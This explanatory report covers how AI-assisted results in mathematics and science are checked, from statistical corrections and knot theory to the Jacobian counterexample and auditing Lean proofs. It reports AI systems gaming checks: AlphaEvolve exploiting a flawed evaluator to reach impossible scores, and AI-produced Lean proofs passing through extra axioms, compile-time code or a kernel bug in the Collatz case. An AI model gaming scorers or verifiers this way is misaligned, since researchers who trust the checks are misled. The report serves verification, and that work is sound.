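Researchers often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. Suppose a system tests 40 unrelated patterns, and none of them is real. On average two will still pass, and the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5 per cent threshold by the number of patterns tested, so each of the 40 has to pass at 0.125 per cent.

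Wachs applied this correction when comparing two groups of elliptic curves at 40 points along a scale. A standard error measures how far chance typically moves a figure. A single comparison would need a difference of 1.96 standard errors, but with 40 comparisons the threshold rises to 3.23, and 31 of the 40 differences passed it.

A pattern can pass a strict threshold and still be tiny. In another of Wachs's tests, 67 of 100 comparisons passed, although no correlation was larger than 0.023. A correlation of that size accounts for about 0.05 per cent of the variation. Correlations this small were detectable only because the samples were so large. One of the 100 groups had about 15 million pairs of curves and primes.

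The correction for multiple testing requires a count of every pattern the system tried, including those it discarded. If an AI system reports the best of 10,000 patterns, the usual 5 per cent significance threshold should fall to 0.0005 per cent. When nobody kept count, the safest course is to write down the exact pattern and test it once on fresh data.

### From a network to a theorem about knots

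The best outcome is to replace the network with a statement, as Davies and colleagues did for knots. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Its *signature* is a whole number that topologists calculate using algebra. For most knots, the space around the loop also has a natural hyperbolic geometry, in which one can measure lengths and volumes. Before their work, nobody knew of a connection between this geometry and the signature.

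The work began as follows:

1. The team calculated the signature and about a dozen geometric measurements for some 2.7 million knots.
2. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. On held-out knots it was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with a baseline of 25 per cent, and it was never off by more than 2.
3. They used *attribution*, which means working out which inputs a network's predictions depend on. For each measurement, they calculated how much the network's error changes when that measurement changes slightly, and averaged this over the knots. Three numbers stood out.
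4. They trained a new network on those three numbers alone, and it did as well as the first.

The three numbers describe a tube around the knot. If we cut open the surface of the tube and lay it flat, it becomes a parallelogram. One side, the longitude λ, runs along the knot, and the other, the meridian μ, runs once around the tube. The measurements were the length of λ and the two coordinates of μ, which mathematicians write together as a complex number. The mathematicians on the team combined them into a new quantity, the *natural slope*:

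slope(*K*) = Re(λ/μ)

Here Re means the real part, and the slope measures how far the parallelogram leans away from a rectangle. A straight-line model using only the slope also predicted the signature with 78 per cent accuracy, so this one formula captured everything the network had extracted.

The slope turned out to be close to twice the signature. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. The stevedore knot has λ = 3.9279 and μ = 0.7237 + 1.0160*i*, so its slope is about 1.83. Its signature is 0, so the gap between the slope and twice the signature is about 1.8. A more complicated knot has a slope of about −18.6 and a signature of −8, which leaves a gap of about 2.6.

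The team first conjectured that the knot's volume limits this gap. In symbols, there are constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot *K* with signature σ(*K*),

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| < *c*₁ vol(*K*) + *c*₂

The conjecture is false, although several large sets of knots, chosen in different ways, supported it. The team suspected that certain unusual knots might violate it, generated about 36,000 of them from braids, and found counterexamples.

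Adding full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction shows why volume is not enough. Each twist changes the slope by about 9 but changes twice the signature by only about 8, so the gap grows by about 1 per twist. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists there are, so no choice of constants can make the conjecture true. Random knots presumably contain few such long twists, which would explain why the problem did not show up in the earlier data.

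Twisting does shrink another measurement, the injectivity radius. Roughly speaking, this is the size of the largest ball that fits into the tightest part of the space around the knot without overlapping itself. It had also ranked high in the attribution results. The corrected statement uses it, and the team proved that there is a constant *c* such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* vol(*K*) / inj(*K*)³

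The twists shrink the radius, which makes the right-hand side large enough to allow the gap. Calculations show that *c* must be at least about 0.234, and the team thinks 0.3 may be enough.

### Whether the network was needed

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the network had received too much credit. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), he divides the project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two of them, training the network and selecting the three measurements. People chose the original measurements, invented the slope, looked for counterexamples and wrote the proof. Davis argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough, because there were millions of examples and only twelve inputs, three of which mattered. A network with about 200,000 weights is better suited to images or text, where there are many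 inputs and no small group of them determines the answer.

DeepMind (2021) gives attribution a larger role, crediting it with guiding Marc Lackenby, one of the mathematicians, to the slope. The accounts differ mainly over how much credit this guidance deserves. Davis did not run the alternative to test his claim. If μ = *a* + *bi*, the slope is λ*a*/(*a*² + *b*²), so a straight-line fit to the original measurements might have done much worse than the network. But Davis also suggests support vector machines, an older method that can fit curved relationships, and it is quite possible that they would have found the same three numbers.

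Davis, who admits he knows little about knot theory, does not dispute the theorem. Its proof does not use the network, so the theorem would be true even if the network's accuracy had been a fluke. His criticism is still useful to someone checking a result, because it is easier to see what a simple method has found than what a complex one has.

Davis thought the network did more in the project's other half, on the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials that Williamson studies. Its inputs were graphs with up to 362,880 points. That work also produced a theorem and a stronger conjecture that the team checked on about three million cases without finding an exception. After what happened with the knots, those checks are a good reason to look for a proof but not to assume that one exists.

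### Murmurations of elliptic curves

Mathematicians have had more trouble proving another pattern that came out of machine learning. The *rank* of an elliptic curve describes its solutions in fractions. There are finitely many if the rank is 0 and infinitely many if it is higher. Ranks are hard to calculate, but a related list of numbers, with one number *a*ₚ for each prime *p*, is easy. To find *a*ₚ, mathematicians count the pairs (*x*, *y*) that satisfy the equation when only remainders on division by *p* matter, add one for a "point at infinity", and subtract the total from *p* + 1. For *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1 and *p* = 5, eight pairs work, so *a*₅ = 6 − 9 = −3.

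Yang-Hui He and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs, to predict rank from the first thousand of these numbers. It distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with about 96 per cent accuracy, and rank 0 from rank 2 with more than 99 per cent. But for years he had found that such methods detected patterns without giving any new insight into the mathematics (Thomas, 2024, *The murmuration conjecture*). The clue this time came from principal component analysis, which reduced the thousand numbers for each curve to two. Yang-Hui He called it the simplest kind of machine learning, which fits Davis's point about simple methods.

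Alexey Pozdnyakov, then an undergraduate, wanted to know why the predictions worked. He took about 9,500 curves with conductors between 7,500 and 10,000. (The conductor is a number that summarises the primes at which a curve behaves badly.) For each prime, he averaged *a*ₚ separately over the curves of rank 0 and those of rank 1. The plotted averages formed two waves that were almost mirror images. The group thought they looked like flocks of starlings and called them murmurations.

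Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024) explains that the discovery involved some luck. The database happened to list curves by conductor, and the waves would have disappeared in another order. Similar equations can have very different conductors: *y*² = *x*³ − 11*x* + 6 has conductor 17, but changing the minus to a plus makes it 100,736. Experts also normally rescale the numbers, but Pozdnyakov didn't, which left the waves large enough to notice.

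Andrew Sutherland then tested the pattern on a new set of more than a billion curves that he had calculated, and the waves kept their shape as the conductors grew. Sutherland says in *The power of pictures* that the rank predictions worked for curves of small conductor "but not in general". The 96 per cent accuracy held only for curves like those in the database.

*Unveiling Arithmetic Statistics of Congruent Number Elliptic Curves via Data Science* (2025) looked for the waves in one special family of curves and found none. The waves also disappear when researchers order curves by height, a measure of the size of *A* and *B*, and take plain averages at each prime. In *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*, Sawin and Sutherland (2025) made them visible again by first adding up *a*ₚ for each curve over a range of primes proportional to its conductor.

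Nina Zubrilina proved the first exact formula in 2023. It covers modular forms, a much larger class of objects of which elliptic curves are only a small part. The average over a whole class does not determine the average over a small part of it, so her theorem does not prove the pattern for elliptic curves.

Sawin and Sutherland came closer by proving a formula for elliptic curves ordered by height, but it averages over whole numbers with no small prime factors instead of over the primes. They conjecture that the same formula holds for primes, and it agreed well with data for curves up to height 2²⁸. The data fell slightly below the prediction, but the gap seemed to shrink as they added more curves. Kumar (2026) showed in *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* that a related formula holds over much shorter ranges, again without restricting it to primes.

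| Setting | What mathematicians have established |
|---|---|
| Modular forms | A theorem with an exact formula |
| Elliptic curves by height, averaged over numbers with no small prime factors | A theorem with an exact formula |
| Elliptic curves by height, averaged over primes | A conjectured formula that agrees well with data |
| Elliptic curves by conductor, as Pozdnyakov plotted them | Strong numerical evidence but no proof |

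The original pattern, in elliptic curves, is still unproved. Cowan (2023), in *Murmurations and explicit formulas*, suggested a reason for it, but the argument leaves out an error term that nobody understands. *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) still called the case of elliptic curves mysterious. Sawin and Sutherland see little prospect of even a partial proof in the original setting, because mathematicians have almost no statistical theorems about curves ordered by conductor. But the numerical evidence keeps growing. Wachs compared the waves for rank 0 curves with conductors from 10,000 to 50,000 and from 50,000 to 100,000, and found a correlation of 0.998.

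Researchers have also studied what a rank-predicting network learns. IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, describes a study by eight mathematicians and physicists that found both the murmurations and Mestre–Nagao sums inside such a network. Number theorists were already using these sums, which are weighted sums of the *a*ₚ, to estimate ranks, so part of the network's seemingly mysterious ability was a known method.

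### Relying on a pattern without an explanation

People often rely on things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen it work. If a network has been right for 95 per cent of 10,000 recent patients at a hospital, the hospital has good reason to expect about the same accuracy for the next hundred. An explanation of the network's pattern might add little to that estimate, and the explanation could be wrong.

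But the next hundred patients have to resemble the earlier ones. If the hospital buys a new scanner or opens a ward for sicker patients, the old figure may no longer apply. An explanation helps people predict which changes matter. People can predict that the leaf network will fail at the new farm if they know it relies on the card, but not if they know only that it scored 90 per cent.

Tested accuracy is enough for some uses but not for others. A mathematician might use a model that predicts the ranks of elliptic curves to choose which curves to study, since a wrong guess wastes only some time and a later calculation can correct it. The same accuracy would not justify a claim about all elliptic curves. A laboratory can use a network's predictions about which compounds kill a bacterium to decide what to test first, but it still has to run the tests.

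People who use an unexplained pattern can keep testing it. Suppose a network is normally right 90 per cent of the time, and a hospital has experts check 200 of its new cases each month. The network should get about 180 right. It would get 165 or fewer right by chance only about once in a thousand months, so a result that low would probably mean something had changed. The hospital would learn this only after the network had misread some patients' images, so this kind of monitoring suits uses in which a month of extra errors does little harm.

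## Running the result: programs, constructions and laboratory tests

People can only come to trust an unexplained network case by case, but a single calculation can confirm an unexplained mathematical object. Programs are nearly as easy to test, provided the test measures the right thing. Laboratory experiments take longer, and scientists can disagree about how to interpret the results.

### A grid of 446,224 signs

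Any two rows of a Hadamard matrix agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians write this rule as *HH*ᵀ = *nI*, where *H* is the matrix and *n* is its order, the number of rows. *H*ᵀ is the transpose, which turns the rows of *H* into columns, and *I* is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of *HH*ᵀ is the sum of the products of matching entries in rows *i* and *j* of *H*. This sum must be *n* when *i* = *j*, which always holds when the entries are ±1, and 0 otherwise.

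This is a Hadamard matrix of order 4:

```
+  +  +  +
+  −  +  −
+  +  −  −
+  −  −  +
```

The second and third rows give 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The other five pairs also give 0, and each row gives 4 with itself, so the product is 4*I*. A wrong sign is easy to detect. If the plus in the bottom right corner becomes a minus, the last row gives −2 with the first row and 2 with the other two. In a matrix of order 668, one wrong sign would make 667 pairs of rows give a nonzero result. The calculation uses only whole numbers, so it has no rounding errors.

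On 12 August 2026, Alpöge and two colleagues announced twelve Hadamard matrices, including one of order 668. According to Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026), in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, the twelve filled every gap in the known orders below 2,000. The announcement consisted of a string of signs and a short program to assemble the matrices, and did not explain how anyone had found them. *New Hadamard matrices* (2026) describes a test of the order 668 matrix, run on a phone using about 20 lines of Python written by an AI coding tool. A program that short is easy to read, so readers can check it themselves instead of trusting the tool that wrote it.

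Egan and colleagues also verified the matrices and worked out how they are built. The one of order 668 comes from four strings of 166 signs, with a border four places wide. Each string is written around a circle and compared with a copy of itself shifted by some number of places. Multiplying the signs that line up and adding the products gives a total for each string, and the four totals must sum to −4 for every possible shift. With strings of length 2, ++, +−, +− and +− give 2 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −4, and the same method produces a matrix of order 12. For order 668, this reduced the number of signs to search for from 446,224 to 664.

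That still leaves a huge number of possibilities, and the finished matrix doesn't show how the search got through them. Five of the twelve do contain a clue, because their strings contain all frequencies at unusually equal strength. Egan and colleagues estimate that at most about one in 10^17 solutions of the same type would be this even, which suggests that the search considered only strings of this kind. They found no such clue for order 668.

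Hadamard's conjecture is that a Hadamard matrix exists for every order divisible by 4, and no finite list of examples can prove it. Egan and colleagues added their own matrices for sixteen more orders, but they still list 95 orders up to 10,000 with no known example. The smallest is now 2,396.

### Three points that end up in the same place

A single counterexample was enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take in several numbers and produce new ones using only addition and multiplication. A map with three inputs and three outputs has nine rates of change, one for each pair of an input and an output. The *Jacobian determinant* combines these rates into one number, which measures how the map stretches small volumes. The map is reversible near any point where this number isn't zero. According to the conjecture, if the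 determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

On 19 July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three numbers:

1. (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
2. *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
3. 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map sends three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second output is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points.

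The determinant takes more work to check. It is easy to calculate when *x* and *y* are both 0, where it equals −2 whatever *z* is, but the conjecture requires it to be constant everywhere. A checker therefore has to multiply out the whole expression and confirm that every term containing *x*, *y* or *z* cancels. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026), which builds on the map, notes that people can do this by hand or with a computer using exact fractions.

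Kevin Buzzard says in Roytburg (2026), *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that the result had already passed a check in Lean by the time he woke up in London the next morning. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated 20 July, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently checked the determinant and the three points in Isabelle, another proof assistant. They make no claim about maps with two inputs and two outputs, for which the conjecture is still open. Liu notes that experts mostly care about that case.

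### Explaining the counterexample afterwards

The calculation does not explain why such a map exists. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports from Terence Tao's analysis that, for a typical map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients would have to vanish, with only 360 numbers to adjust. Akhil Mathew, the Chicago mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that people could check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University, who was less impressed, says in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* that the counterexample mostly shows that there are a lot of polynomials.

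Explanations of the counterexample followed within days. Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) dates an infinite family of similar maps to 20 July and a geometric account to 23 July. Tao's explanation on his blog, What's new, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), starts from the fact that a cubic such as (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, one for each choice of linear factor. Multiplying the two factors gives the same cubic each time, so three inputs share one output.

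The multiplication is still reversible near each input, provided the linear factor shares no root with the quadratic and we fix the scale of the factors. A small change moves the roots only slightly, so we can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. With one more restriction, the set of inputs is ordinary three-dimensional space in different coordinates. Tao could verify this by calculation, but he had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

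Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know whether someone could have found the map without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) starts from the fact that the map's third output factors as *x*(2 − 3*xy* − *x*²*z*). This factorisation alone rules out a polynomial inverse, because substituting such an inverse into the third output would give a single variable, which can't factor in this way.

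Van den Essen looked for another map whose third output factors, made the simplest choice he could at each step, and solved for the remaining coefficients. The result was Alpöge's map in different coordinates. His derivation convincingly explains how the map fits together, but he knew that a solution existed and took his starting point from it. Someone working before July 2026 would have had no reason to expect these simple choices to lead to a solution.

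Other people could use the counterexample without waiting for an explanation. One example is *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026). Its human author told ChatGPT that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a related conjecture might fail too. ChatGPT produced a four-variable counterexample to the related conjecture, and Claude then found one in three variables.

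### Letting a program keep score

Some AI systems check thousands of objects while they search. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) builds a benchmark from problems of this kind, which are hard to solve but have answers that a program can check. The program that scores the candidates is an *evaluator*. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses one in a loop:

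1. **Propose.** A language model receives some of the better programs found so far and writes altered versions.
2. **Run.** A computer runs each new program within a time limit.
3. **Score.** The evaluator, which the user normally supplies, gives each program a number.
4. **Keep.** The programs with the highest scores become the starting material for the next round.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer to most of them and improved on it for several. In most cases it evolved programs that searched for mathematical objects, rather than evolving the objects themselves. A program might have 100 seconds to improve on the best object so far, and it was scored on what it found.

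The score doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own work, which avoids the problems with self-checks. But the loop keeps whatever scores well, including candidates that do so only because of a flaw in the evaluator. A system testing thousands of constructions may well find a flaw that a person testing one would probably never hit. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was an evaluator that checked only a limited number of points for a condition that had to hold everywhere.

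Suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator tests it only at whole numbers. The function (*x* − 3)(*x* − 4) passes because it is zero at 3 and 4 and positive at every other whole number, yet at 3.5 it is −1/4. Testing at every multiple of 0.1 would catch this function but would pass (*x* − 3)(*x* − 3.1). A strict evaluator would use algebra. A quadratic *x*² + *bx* + *c* is never negative exactly when *b*² is at most 4*c*. For (*x* − 3)(*x* − 4), *b*² is 49 and 4*c* is 48, so the function fails.

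The clearest real case was the first problem the team tried, which was to find a function that overlaps strongly with every copy of itself shifted by up to 1. The score was the smallest of these overlaps, divided by the square of the function's total size. Mathematicians already had a function that scored about 0.37 and a proof that no function could score more than 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that got an impossibly high score by exploiting the evaluator's method of estimating areas.

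A score like that is easy to reject because it breaks the proven limit, but on a problem with no known limit it could be mistaken for a new record. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions, which are flat on intervals of a fixed width. The evaluator can then calculate areas exactly by adding up rectangles, so irregular behaviour between sample points can't distort the score. In a related problem, a step function with 50,000 steps raised the best known value from 0.8892 to 0.961.

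### Rounding and exact arithmetic

Rounding can produce similar errors, because computers normally store numbers to about 16 significant digits. For example, 10^16 + 1 rounds to 10^16. If a candidate's true value is 10^16 − (10^16 + 1) = −1, the computer gets 0, and the candidate wrongly passes a test that requires a value of at least 0. Long polynomials often contain large terms that nearly cancel, so rounding can easily give the wrong sign.

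Georgiev and colleagues compared two evaluators for a problem whose score depended on where a function last changed sign. One used ordinary rounded arithmetic and was fast but "leaky", while the other used exact fractions and was slower but more reliable. In a related problem about packing spheres, they had to use extra digits and exact fractions. A sensible compromise is to search with the fast evaluator and recheck the best candidates with the exact one, since only reported candidates need the slower test.

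A small numerical error is sometimes harmless, but someone has to prove that it is. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Its evaluator added up all the overlaps, but because of rounding, the total might never reach exactly zero. The team accepted a total below about 10^−20 because a mathematical argument then shows that an arrangement with no overlaps exists nearby.

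One exact test uses arrows with whole-number coordinates that point from the centre towards the spheres. If the distance between every two arrow tips is at least the length of the longest arrow, the angle between every two arrows is at least 60 degrees, so the spheres don't overlap. The squares of these distances and lengths are whole numbers, so a program can compare them without rounding.

The best proven upper limit in 11 dimensions is 868, so larger arrangements may still exist.

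An evaluator also can't test infinitely many cases. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a rule that would build small sets with a certain geometric property for every prime of a certain type, but the evaluator could test the rule only on particular primes. Another Google system, Deep Think, then derived formulas for the size of the sets, which the team compared with counts. For one construction, a third system produced a formal proof. In four dimensions there was no exact formula to compare with the counts, so the mathematicians checked the proof themselves.

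*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that acceptance by a reliable evaluator is strong evidence, but that only some parts of science have such evaluators. For many claims about the physical world, a program can score a prediction but can't determine whether it is correct.

### What the A-Lab made

In November 2023 a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, in *Nature*. The team gave it 58 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Models trained partly on published papers suggested recipes, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and examined the products. The team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days.

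The A-Lab identified its powdered products by X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the spacing of the layers, so each crystal structure produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. Software compared the measured patterns with patterns calculated from the predicted structures, then adjusted the calculated patterns to fit the data (Rietveld refinement) and estimated how much of each compound the product contained. The A-Lab counted a target as made if it formed more than half of the product.

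In a 2024 reanalysis in *PRX Energy*, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, Robert Palgrave of University College London and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that the automated fitting was not reliable enough. They also judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which some elements were mixed at random, whereas the predictions had given each element its own fixed positions.

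A simplified example shows why the two are easy to confuse. Suppose layers of iron and chromium alternate, 4 ångströms (4 ten-billionths of a metre) apart. The pattern repeats every 8 ångströms, and a common type of X-ray gives peaks at about 11 and 22 degrees. If the metals are mixed at random instead, every layer is the same on average, so the pattern repeats every 4 ångströms and the 11-degree peak disappears.

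That peak is the evidence for the ordered compound, but it is very weak. Its strength depends on how differently the two metals scatter X-rays, and they scatter them similarly because iron has 26 electrons and chromium has 24. The 11-degree peak would be less than 1 per cent as strong as the one at 22 degrees, so background noise could hide it. The strong peaks alone would fit the new compound and the old one equally well.

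Ceder's team accepted that a human expert could fit the patterns better than its software had, but maintained that the A-Lab had shown a laboratory could make predicted compounds without human help. So part of the disagreement is about which claim the experiment supports. A robot that makes a known compound from a new recipe is useful, but it has not discovered a material. To find out which compound a powder contains, chemists can look specifically for the weak peaks, or use neutrons, which distinguish iron from chromium much better than X-rays do.

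### Two drug targets out of three

In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and Google asked Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and rank hypotheses, for new ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. It proposed targeting three kinds of protein that help control which genes are active. The researchers tested drugs against all three on small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. Drugs against two of the three reduced the signs of scarring without poisoning the cells. One of the drugs was already approved to treat cancer.

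Whether two successes out of three is impressive depends on how often other plausible drugs would pass the same test. If a third of them would, a system choosing among them at random would get at least two successes in three attempts about 26 per cent of the time. A trial comparing the system's choices with drugs chosen by experts and drugs chosen at random would show whether the system's were any better, but it would need many more than three drugs in each group.

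The result also leaves the cause uncertain. Proteins of this kind affect many genes at once, so a drug might reduce scarring for a different reason than the system proposed. A researcher could test the explanation by blocking the same protein another way, such as by switching off its gene. If the scarring does not fall, the drug may still be useful, but the proposed explanation is probably wrong. Even if it does, tissue in a dish has no immune system or blood supply like a patient's, so only a clinical trial can show whether the drug helps people.

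## Checking a proof by machine

A computer can check a mathematical proof straight away if someone has written it in a suitable language, whereas an experiment takes time. A *proof assistant* is software for writing and checking such proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Microsoft developed Lean, a proof assistant, in the early 2010s to verify software, and that its use soon spread to mathematics.

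### A theorem in three lines

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) :
    q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first two lines give the *statement* that, for any propositions *p* and *q*, if *h* is a proof of "*p* and *q*" (∧ means "and"), then "*q* and *p*" is true. The last line is the *proof term*, an expression that builds the proof from *h*. The first half of *h*, written h.1, proves *p*, and the second half, h.2, proves *q*. Putting them in the opposite order gives a proof of "*q* and *p*".

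The *kernel* is the part of Lean that works out what a proof term proves and compares this with the statement. Suppose the statement is "*q* and *p*", and someone writes ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, where h.1 proves *p* and h.2 proves *q*. This term proves "*p* and *q*", so Lean rejects it, even though the two claims are equivalent. Programmers call this kind of comparison *type checking*. A compiler does something similar when it rejects code that adds a number to a word.

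Nobody writes a long proof entirely in this style. Authors use *tactics*, commands that run small programs to search for a proof term. Even if a tactic has bugs or a language model wrote the whole file, the kernel should reject any incorrect proof term.

If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions the statement uses. A reader no longer has to trust the author, or know whether the author was a person or a model. The reader still has to trust the kernel, a small program that many people can inspect, and the statement, which a person has to read. A language model can accept a wrong argument because it resembles a right one, but the kernel only applies fixed rules.

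### Auditing a Lean proof

A file of Lean code is not necessarily a proof. In early 2026, just before the First Proof group revealed its own solutions, Tao warned that if an AI system writes a Lean proof without supervision from a Lean expert, the certificate may be "unsatisfactory or even worthless". The possible faults he listed were extra axioms, malicious code that runs during compilation, and subtle errors in the formal statement that let someone prove it on a technicality. To find errors in the statement, an auditor has to compare it with the announced claim. The other two are technical faults, which an auditor can look for in a fixed order.

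**Compiling a clean copy.** The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that the code has to belong to a project, whose files record the exact versions of Lean and every library it uses, so that anyone can compile it on another computer. The auditor should start from the source code, because the author could have tampered with the compiled files. This step alone eliminates many claims. Rute (2025) says on the Lean community's forum that proofs by cranks and AI systems often don't compile.

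**Look for "sorry".** Lean lets authors leave a gap in a proof and mark it with the word "sorry", which is useful for planning a long argument. This compiles:

```
theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  sorry
```

If part of a proof is missing and marked with the placeholder `sorry`, Lean gives a warning but no error, and later theorems can use the result even if it is false. When 99 of a project's 100 lemmas have full proofs, the whole difficulty may still be in the one that doesn't.

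**List the axioms.** The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, shows everything the theorem assumes without proof. Three axioms are standard:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat equivalent objects as one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, without saying which.

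A "sorry" appears in this list as `sorryAx`, even if it is in a lemma far from the main theorem. Any other entry needs an explanation, because an author can declare a famous conjecture to be an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Rute would not rule out an axiom that stands for an important earlier theorem that is too hard to formalise, but he thinks every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

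On 29 November 2026, a group called Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method of the Riemann proof to the zeta functions of some larger number systems. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an outside check the next day found that the code compiled and used exactly the three extra axioms the group had declared. Somebody still has to confirm that those axioms match the published theorems they stand for.

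Some extra entries in the list of axioms come from shortcuts. The tactic `native_decide` runs a calculation as ordinary compiled code, so the user has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published also exploited a fault outside the kernel, in a function that extracts parts of strings, and listing the axioms exposes it.

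The axiom list doesn't show assumptions that are part of the theorem itself. Rute mentions contradictory variables placed before a theorem. If a file introduces a whole number *n* that is both less than 3 and greater than 5, every claim about *n* can be proved, and the list still looks normal.

**Checking a proof includes ruling out interference during compilation.** A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it. This is called *metaprogramming* and is usually harmless, since every tactic is such a program. But hostile code could add a theorem to Lean's records without sending its proof to the kernel, or change what the axiom command prints. Such code could also arrive through a library that the project downloads (notice on the Openwall security mailing list, 2026).

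The remedy is to export the finished proof to a file that contains statements and proof terms but no code to run, and to check that file in a separate process. For this, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which also compares the theorem with a copy of the statement that the auditor trusts.

**A proof can be checked again with an independent checker.** Several people have written their own versions of the kernel. The best known is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. If two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug.

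### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, both the official kernel and nanoda accepted a false proof. The Collatz conjecture, which nobody has proved, says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that contained no "sorry". Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a bug in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can have no proof. Anything follows from `False`:

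```
theorem anything (p : Prop) (h : False) : p :=
  h.elim
```

A kernel that accepts a proof of `False` can be made to accept any statement, including the Collatz conjecture or its negation.

skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the Lean developers' explanation of the mistake. In Lean, an author defines a new kind of object by listing the ways to build one. A tree, for example, might be a label together with a list of smaller trees. Because this definition uses lists of the thing it defines, the kernel creates an auxiliary definition to handle them. Some definitions also have a parameter that none of the building instructions mentions. The kernel dropped such parameters from the auxiliary definition and so never checked them, so someone could use a meaningless expression as one and derive `False` from it.

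nanoda did check that spot, but it had an unrelated bug in another place. Kumar's proof used, in the spot that the kernel never inspected, an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. Bailey's program had received a fix about a week before Gopinathan's report, so only an out-of-date copy failed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. A checker in a different programming language is therefore not always an independent one.

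The developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report and released a new version the same day. Lean's release notes (2026) say that the bug could be exploited even against comparator, and advise anyone who might receive dishonest proofs to update nanoda too.

Other proofs could not have triggered the bug by accident. The part of Lean that reads ordinary source code checks the parameter and rejects the meaningless expression, so an exploit had to use metaprogramming to send its definition directly to the kernel. Anyone can recheck an older proof with the corrected version, which will reject it if it depends on the bug.

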